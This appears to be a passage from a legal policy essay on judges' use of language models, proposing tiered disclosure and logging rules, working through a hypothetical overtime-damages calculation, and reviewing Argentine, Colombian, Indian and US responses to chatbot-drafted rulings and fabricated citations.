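Full notice of every use of a language model would give the parties too much to read. A court could instead base its duty to disclose on what the parties can already see and answer. One version, which no court has tested, would require nothing for spelling or search, a log for summaries, and notice before any decision in which model output bears on a disputed fact or the outcome.

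| What the model does | What chambers does | What the parties receive | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling, finds documents, suggests names to remove before publication | Checks the result | Nothing | None |
| Summarizes filings or testimony | Logs the prompt, output, tool, version and checker | A standing notice on the court's website that chambers does this and keeps a log | None |
| Produces output that bears on a disputed fact or on the outcome | Sends both sides a notice before deciding | The prompt, output, model version and sources, and a date for replies | About two weeks |

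English judges already use AI in the first of these ways. According to the New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026), they write a judgment normally, then a tool suggests changes for an anonymized version, and they may accept or ignore the suggestions. Telling the parties about this would achieve nothing.

Telling the parties about the output would not make it evidence. A judge who has asked a model about the butter still can't rely on the answer unless she may take judicial notice of the fact or a party proves it. Telling the parties lets both sides see what she has read, much as draft Rule 707 would require a party to give advance notice of AI output it wants to offer.

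### A wage-loss claim

In a hypothetical case, a rented loading ramp collapses and injures a warehouse worker. She misses 50 weeks of work and sues the ramp company, and a judge hears the case without a jury. Both sides agree that she lost $44,000 in regular pay, but they disagree about overtime, which paid $33 an hour. She says she would have worked about six overtime hours a week and earned $9,900. The company replies that the warehouse lost its biggest customer 20 weeks after the accident and that overtime then stopped.

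A clerk uses a search tool to find every mention of overtime in the transcript. The court does not notify the parties, and the case is not delayed.

A model summarizes the testimony in a worker's case, and the clerk spends ten minutes logging it. The summary leaves out a supervisor's statement that the remaining staff kept working overtime after the customer left. The worker doesn't learn of the omission, but she has the transcript. If the judge rules that no witness supported her, she can point to the supervisor's statement there.

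The judge then uploads a year of payslips and asks the model to estimate the overtime the worker lost during her 50 weeks off. The model finds 208 hours of overtime in 52 weeks, or four hours a week, and multiplies to get $6,600. Every number comes from the evidence, and the arithmetic is right. The total falls between the two sides' positions, so it looks like a fair compromise.

The estimate bears on a disputed fact, so the judge sends both sides the prompt, the answer, the model's version and a list of the payslips. She also tells them that she is considering an award of $6,600 for overtime.

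The worker's lawyer sees that the model divided by 52 weeks, although the worker had been on unpaid parental leave for 13 of them. Dividing the 208 hours by the other 39 weeks gives 5⅓ hours a week, or $8,800 over the 50 weeks. The company's lawyer objects that the prompt was written as if overtime would have continued for all 50 weeks, which was in dispute. If overtime stopped after 20 weeks, the corrected weekly average gives $3,520.

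The judge now has to choose between $8,800 and $3,520, depending on whether she believes that overtime continued. The model's $6,600 fits neither account. The worker's reply also quotes the supervisor, so the notice has returned to the judge the testimony that the summary left out.

Each side gets seven days to reply and three more to answer the other, and the judge takes two more days to finish, so the notice delays the decision by 12 days. If each lawyer spends three hours on it at $300 an hour, it also costs the parties $1,800, about a third of the $5,280 difference between the two possible results. That is expensive, but without the notice the worker might receive $2,200 too little and have to pay for an appeal to recover it.

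The judge could have avoided most of the cost by asking both sides at the end of the trial to calculate the overtime on each theory. A notice rule that pushed judges to ask the parties instead of a chatbot would be working well.

The delay would be longer if she had asked the model how long such an injury normally keeps someone off work. The answer would come from outside the record, so the parties might want to call a doctor, which could easily take a month or more. She would usually do better to drop the question and decide on the medical evidence she has.

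### Where the lines blur

A judge who uses AI to search the evidence may go on to make a claim about the facts based on the results. According to the New Law Journal, Sir Colin Birss, a senior English judge, has said that an expert witness who uses AI to sift through documents need not declare it unless she states that the ones she found are the only important ones. A judge who writes that "no witness testified that overtime continued" is making the same kind of statement. If she relies on a search or a summary for it, somebody has to read the testimony before she writes it.

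Birss's own practice tests the lowest tier. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that he uploads each finished judgment to the judiciary's secure chatbot to look for inconsistencies. Most of what it finds will be trivial. But in the wage case it might show that the judge found in one paragraph that overtime continued and calculated in another as if it had stopped, and fixing that could shift $5,280 from one party to the other. The judge doesn't need to notify anyone if she corrects the slip from findings she had already made, because the parties have argued about them. If she wants to rely on a new reason for preferring one result, she should hear from both sides first, whether the chatbot suggested it or she thought of it herself.

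The harder weakness is that the judge decides which tier her own query belongs in. If she thinks a query is harmless, she will send no notice, and the parties can't challenge a choice they don't know about. Logging every substantive query, including the ones a judge considers harmless, would at least let a court audit a sample later. It would also help supply the evidence that Williams says courts lack on how often these tools fail, how badly, and how often a reviewer catches the failure. He points out that New York's approval of a tool means that it is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular task.

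Notice does little when the parties won't respond to it. In the Los Angeles court that reviews default judgments in bulk, the debtors have already failed to respond to a lawsuit. Logging the model's recommendations and having staff recheck a random sample by hand would protect them better than sending each debtor an explanation. In an emergency, the judge may have to rule first and give the parties a chance to respond within days.

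People without lawyers need a notice they can use. A page listing the model's settings will mean little to the warehouse worker if she is representing herself. If the notice began with one sentence saying that the judge is thinking of counting four hours of overtime a week and asking whether that is right, she would probably mention the leave.

Some courts already have a procedure that could deliver these notices without drawing attention to AI. Many California trial judges post a tentative ruling before a hearing, and the parties can then argue against it. If judges did this whenever a calculation or a new fact mattered, the parties could catch a clerk's mistakes as well as a model's, and nobody would have to decide whether a particular tool counted as AI. The tentative ruling has to show how the judge reached the result, because a worker who sees only a proposed total of $50,600 cannot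 discover the 13 weeks of leave.

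## Reviewing and correcting a decision that AI shaped

A tentative ruling lets the parties catch a mistake while the judge can still easily change her mind. Most courts don't issue tentative rulings, so the losing party usually first sees the judge's reasoning in the signed decision, when the rules for changing it favor the winner.

### What the losing side can do

Suppose the refrigeration company loses the bakery's case in a US federal court, and the opinion relies on a concession the technician never made, that the email arrived on Saturday. The company can ask the judge to reconsider, appeal, seek a different judge or complain about her conduct, and it can do several of these at once.

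Reconsideration is the cheapest option. Rule 59(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives the company 28 days from the judgment to request it, and a request within that time also postpones the deadline to appeal. Reconsideration can work quickly when the error is plain, as it did in CorMedix, but the judge can also repair the bad passage and keep the result. After 28 days the company has to use Rule 60(b), which allows up to a year to raise a mistake, new evidence or an opponent's fraud. Later requests rarely succeed. If the company learned two years after the judgment that a chatbot had settled the butter question, it would probably be too late.

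The company has 30 days to appeal. It can also ask for another judge, since a federal judge must step aside if people might reasonably question her impartiality. But the Supreme Court held in *Liteky v. United States* (1994) that a judge's rulings alone almost never show bias. The company has a better chance of getting a new judge if the appeals court reassigns the case, as the Fifth Circuit did with the Mississippi case.

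Anyone may also file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge. The chief judge of the regional appeals court can dismiss a complaint that is really about the merits of a ruling. The company would therefore have a better chance if it complained that the judge signed a draft she hadn't read, rather than that she misdescribed the testimony. If the complaint succeeds, other judges can reprimand her or stop assigning her new cases for a time, but the ruling against the company stays in force.

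### Why a sound challenge can fail

Courts presume that judges do their work properly. In *Harris v. Rivera* (1981), the Supreme Court observed that judges in trials without juries often hear inadmissible evidence, and that appeals courts presume they ignore it. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), it held that findings a judge copies word for word from one side's draft are still the judge's own and can be reversed only if they are clearly wrong. A court might well treat findings copied from a chatbot the same way, but the comparison is weak because the losing side in *Anderson* had seen the draft and answered it at length before the judge adopted it.

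Deliberations are also confidential. Since *Fayerweather v. Ritch* (1904), American courts have refused to let judges testify about how they reached a decision, so the company's lawyer can't question the judge about ChatGPT.

Under Rule 61, the harmless error rule, federal courts must disregard mistakes that don't affect a party's substantial rights. *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946) is the leading explanation of the test in criminal cases. The appeals court should ask whether the error substantially influenced the result, which is a harder question than whether enough evidence remains without the error. In civil cases, the party attacking the ruling normally has to show the harm (*Shinseki v. Sanders*, 2009).

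Together these rules can defeat a party with a good case. The company must show that a chatbot's answer influenced the judge, but it may not ask her, and the court presumes that she ignored it. Courts in Argentina, Colombia and India have recently faced similar problems, and in two of those countries higher and lower courts disagreed about the same ruling.

### A chatbot's leftover sentence in Esquel

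In June 2025 Judge Carlos Richeri, in the town of Esquel in Argentina's Chubut province, convicted Raúl Payalef of breaking into an apartment and stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars, and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The case depended heavily on security camera footage and an expert's comparison of the images with photographs of Payalef and his car. The defense argued that nobody had properly documented how the police obtained the footage, and that the expert had dated his report five days after the examination date he had announced.

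Richeri rejected both arguments in Part IV of his ruling. On the line just above Part IV, he left a sentence that translates as "Here is point IV, re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste."

Neither side raised this on appeal, but the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), noticed it while reviewing both sides' arguments and annulled the conviction on its own initiative. Two months before the conviction, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, had issued directives on generative AI for judges and staff in its *Acuerdo Plenario N° 5435/2025* (2025). They require human review of all output and protection of personal data, and they forbid judges to delegate decisions to a model.

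Judge Carina Estefanía, who wrote the lead opinion, concluded that Richeri had not properly reviewed the text and had apparently given the tool the names of witnesses. She considered the lack of disclosure equally serious. The ruling did not mention AI, and nobody knew the prompt, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could trace his reasoning. She thought he had probably delegated the decision on the two arguments. She also pointed out that Part IV referred to his weighing of the evidence as already done, as if he had relied on the footage before deciding whether it was valid. That may show delegation, but editing sections out of order can produce the same mistake.

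La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025) reported that Richeri had presumably used ChatGPT. The court ordered a new trial before a different judge and sent the file to the province's highest court to investigate Richeri.

The prosecutors challenged the annulment and won. On March 13, 2026, in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, Chubut's high court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, held that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge gives, and that the tools he used to reach them are part of his secret deliberation. Judges have no duty to record those tools. The directives bind them, but a breach doesn't annul a ruling unless it caused a party concrete harm or seriously damaged a constitutional guarantee. The justices sent the case to a new panel to decide Payalef's original appeal.

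They were right that an untraceable draft doesn't prove that a model decided the case. But they also insisted that human control must be real, critical and complete before a judge issues a ruling. If no appeal court may ask how the judge used the model, that requirement depends entirely on the judge's conscience and any disciplinary inquiry.

Payalef had a better argument under the high court's own test. Judge Martín Zacchino, who also sat on the first appeal, noticed that Part IV described the footage as having been shown at trial, though the prosecution had never played it. This false statement concerned a point in dispute, because the defense had complained that the judge convicted Payalef without seeing the video. The high court didn't discuss the error in its opinion.

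Another Argentine court has since taken a similar approach to a lawyer's mistake. According to Diario Judicial's *Podes usar IA y ganar el juicio igual* (2026), an appeal court in Morón found fragments of a chatbot conversation in a lawyer's appeal. It held that using AI is not in itself a ground for nullity, and that the consequences depend on the substance of the arguments and whether anyone was harmed.

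### Colombia's criteria

In Colombia, a mother used the *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights, to sue her autistic son's health insurer over fees for his treatment. The labor judge who heard the appeal asked ChatGPT legal questions, including whether a court should grant this kind of claim. He disclosed this by copying the questions and answers into his reasons, according to a bulletin from the Corte Constitucional (2024).

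In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court found no violation of due process because the judge had reached and justified his decision before consulting ChatGPT, so the tool had not replaced him. For future cases, the court set out criteria that include transparency, verification, privacy and human control. Judges should make clear that they used a tool, for what purpose, and where its output appears, so that the parties can contest it. The court also ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers the judiciary, to send the decision to every court in the country.

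This court would have objected if the judge had let a model do his reasoning. The timing test is sensible, but it relies on the judge's account of when he made up his mind. Here the published questions and answers made that account easier to believe. If Richeri had told the Esquel court that he decided first and then asked a chatbot to tidy Part IV, the court would have had nothing to check his account against.

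### India's rule against any fabricated precedent

In August 2025 a trial judge hearing a land dispute in Vijayawada, India, refused to strike out a report by an advocate commissioner, a lawyer the court had appointed to inspect the property. Her order cited four judgments that do not exist. When the losing side challenged the order, the High Court of Andhra Pradesh asked her for an explanation. She said she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed the cases were real.

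The High Court let the order stand in January 2026. Its decision is indexed online, apparently by mistake, as the Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Unknown vs Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2026). The court held that nonexistent citations are not a reason to set aside an order if the judge applied the correct law correctly. It then looked at real precedents on such reports and found no legal error.

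Five weeks later, two justices of the Supreme Court of India took the opposite view in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), an interim order. They declared that a decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct. They also barred the trial court from relying on the commissioner's report for the time being.

The same justices of the Supreme Court of India gave a full ruling on July 2, 2026, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026). A company tribunal had opened insolvency proceedings against a firm that had guaranteed another company's loans. Its order cited six authorities, of which three did not exist and three were real cases with invented paragraphs. The bank swore that its lawyers had not supplied the citations, so they apparently came from the tribunal's own research. An appeal tribunal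 then repeated all six and affirmed the order.

The justices set both decisions aside. They held that a ruling that relies on fabricated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if it contains only "an iota" of such material and whether or not that material affected the result. They left the insolvency question open and told the tribunal to decide it again, preferably within two weeks. They directed the Bar Council of India to work out guidance and discipline for lawyers who cite fake cases. They called a judge's reliance on such cases a serious lapse but created no disciplinary procedure for judges.

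This rule is easy to apply, and nobody has to guess what influenced the tribunal, but it places a heavy burden on parties who did nothing wrong. The bank had waited almost two years since the first order, had cited nothing false, and may well win again, because the guarantee was written to survive the guarantor's merger with another company. The losing side in any large case now has a reason to search for a single bad citation, however trivial.

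| Court | What it treated as the wrong | What happened to the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel | Undisclosed, untraceable use and probable delegation | Annulled, with a new trial ordered |
| Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut | Concrete harm to a party, or to a constitutional guarantee | Annulment reversed; the ordinary appeal continues |
| Corte Constitucional | A model replacing the judge's reasoning | Stood |
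| Andhra Pradesh High Court | Wrong law, or law wrongly applied | Stood, until the Supreme Court suspended use of the report |
| Supreme Court of India | Any fabricated precedent | Both decisions set aside |

### Matching the test to the fault

When a false citation did not affect the result, the Andhra Pradesh approach fits best. An appeals court decides legal questions afresh, so it can remove the invented case, find the real law and check whether the result holds. If a rehearing costs the parties $5,000 and a wrong result costs the loser $40,000, rehearing every case with a false citation is worthwhile only if it would change more than one result in eight (5,000 ÷ 40,000 = 12.5%). This calculation leaves out the value of deterring careless judges, but discipline can deter them without making the winner pay for the judge's mistake.

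The approach doesn't suit decisions left to the trial judge's discretion, such as whether to accept late evidence, because an appeals court can't know what she would have done without the fake case. It should send those decisions back. It should also send back a ruling whose authorities are mostly false, because that suggests nobody did the research. On that narrower ground, the result in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* is easier to defend than the rule about an iota.

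**A false finding of fact.** US appeals courts defer to a trial judge's findings partly because she saw the witnesses. That reason doesn't apply if a model invented the technician's concession. The appeals court should disregard the concession and ask whether the remaining evidence allows only one answer. If it does, the error was harmless. If the evidence could support either Saturday or Monday as the day the email arrived, the trial court has to decide again, because appeals courts don't normally make findings themselves.

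The same test works for a fact from outside the record, such as the chatbot's answer about the butter. But if the judge did not disclose the query to the parties, the winner should have to show that the answer did not affect the decision. The loser had no chance to object at the time, and requiring the loser to prove harm would reward the secrecy.

**An outcome recommended by a model.** If a judge simply adopts a model's choice of winner, the parties have not received the judge's decision they were entitled to, even if the result is correct. Courts already reverse for some defects regardless of whether the result was correct. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court reversed a conviction because the judge earned money from convictions, however strong the evidence was. The remedy here should be a fresh decision by a different judge, because the first may find it hard to put the model's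 recommendation out of her mind.

It is difficult to prove that AI shaped a decision. Colombia's Supreme Court had unusually good evidence in a case described in El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*. Before the trial had ended, the defense found a draft conviction in the digital file, with an 18-year sentence and an assessment of the evidence. The draft showed signs of AI, but it would have been just as unfair if the judge had written it without AI, so the court could protect the defendant's right to an impartial trial without establishing who wrote it.

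A leftover sentence like the one in Esquel is weaker evidence. It shows that a model produced some of the text and that the judge didn't proofread it, but he may still have decided the question himself. The Andhra Pradesh court handled a similar clue well by asking the judge for a report. Her answer settled the kind of question that the two Chubut courts argued about without asking their judge. If a judge can't or won't explain, the appeal court has a much better reason to order a new decision.

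### Opening the log to an appeal court

An appeal court could check a judge's explanation against a log like the one suggested earlier for chambers. The Chubut high court would object that judges need not account for the material they consider, because having to do so would weaken their independence.

That argument is strong when applied to a judge's reasoning but weak when applied to the information she received. Asking her why she believed the technician intrudes on her deliberation, but asking whether a chatbot supplied a fact does not, or no more than the Florida Supreme Court did when it asked judges whether they had seen secret reports. The parties have a right to a decision based on the record, and an appeals court can't protect that right without knowing whether the judge received other material.

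As a workable compromise, chambers could keep the log until the time for appeal runs out or the appeal ends. The appeals court could ask for it under seal if the decision contains a warning sign, such as leftover chatbot text, a citation to a nonexistent case or testimony that isn't in the transcript. The appeals judges would read the log privately and give the parties only the entries in which a model supplied a fact or recommended a result. A prompt asking for the best argument against the judge's tentative view, for example, would stay sealed. If a log that should exist is missing, the appeals court should stop presuming that the judge worked properly.

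In the US federal courts this would need a new rule, because judges' working papers traditionally belong to the judges. It would also encourage some judges to leave things out of the log. It would do nothing about a polished draft with no visible errors, which only random audits of the logs could find.

### Keeping the withdrawn ruling on the docket

When a judge corrects a ruling, the original version should remain publicly available. Judges Neals and Wingate both removed theirs from public view. Federal Rule 60(a) lets a judge fix clerical mistakes, such as transposed digits in a damages award, with little formality. Invented parties and testimony are not clerical mistakes, and when a judge replaces a ruling without saying so, it is hard for anyone to tell which kind of mistake the judge corrected.

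Other people may already have relied on the first version, as lawyers in another case did with the CorMedix opinion. Someone who follows such a citation to an empty docket entry can't tell whether the judge changed a date or a holding. An appeals court also needs both versions to see whether the judge reconsidered the case or only deleted the errors the parties had listed. The Mississippi replacement still contained a fake precedent, which suggests that the judge only deleted the listed errors.

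One objection to leaving a false opinion online is that it will spread, as the invented *Varghese* decision briefly did, and mislead people and the programs trained on what they post. The court can reduce that risk by stamping every page "withdrawn", linking the opinion to its replacement, and asking legal publishers to load only the new text. It can also black out the names of private people whom the opinion falsely described.

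The correction should also list the errors. The Supreme Court of India did this in a single paragraph, identifying which of the six authorities were missing and which had invented passages. A judge correcting her own ruling could do the same and explain how the errors got in. A clerk could then search for filings and decisions that cite the withdrawn version and send the correction to those courts.
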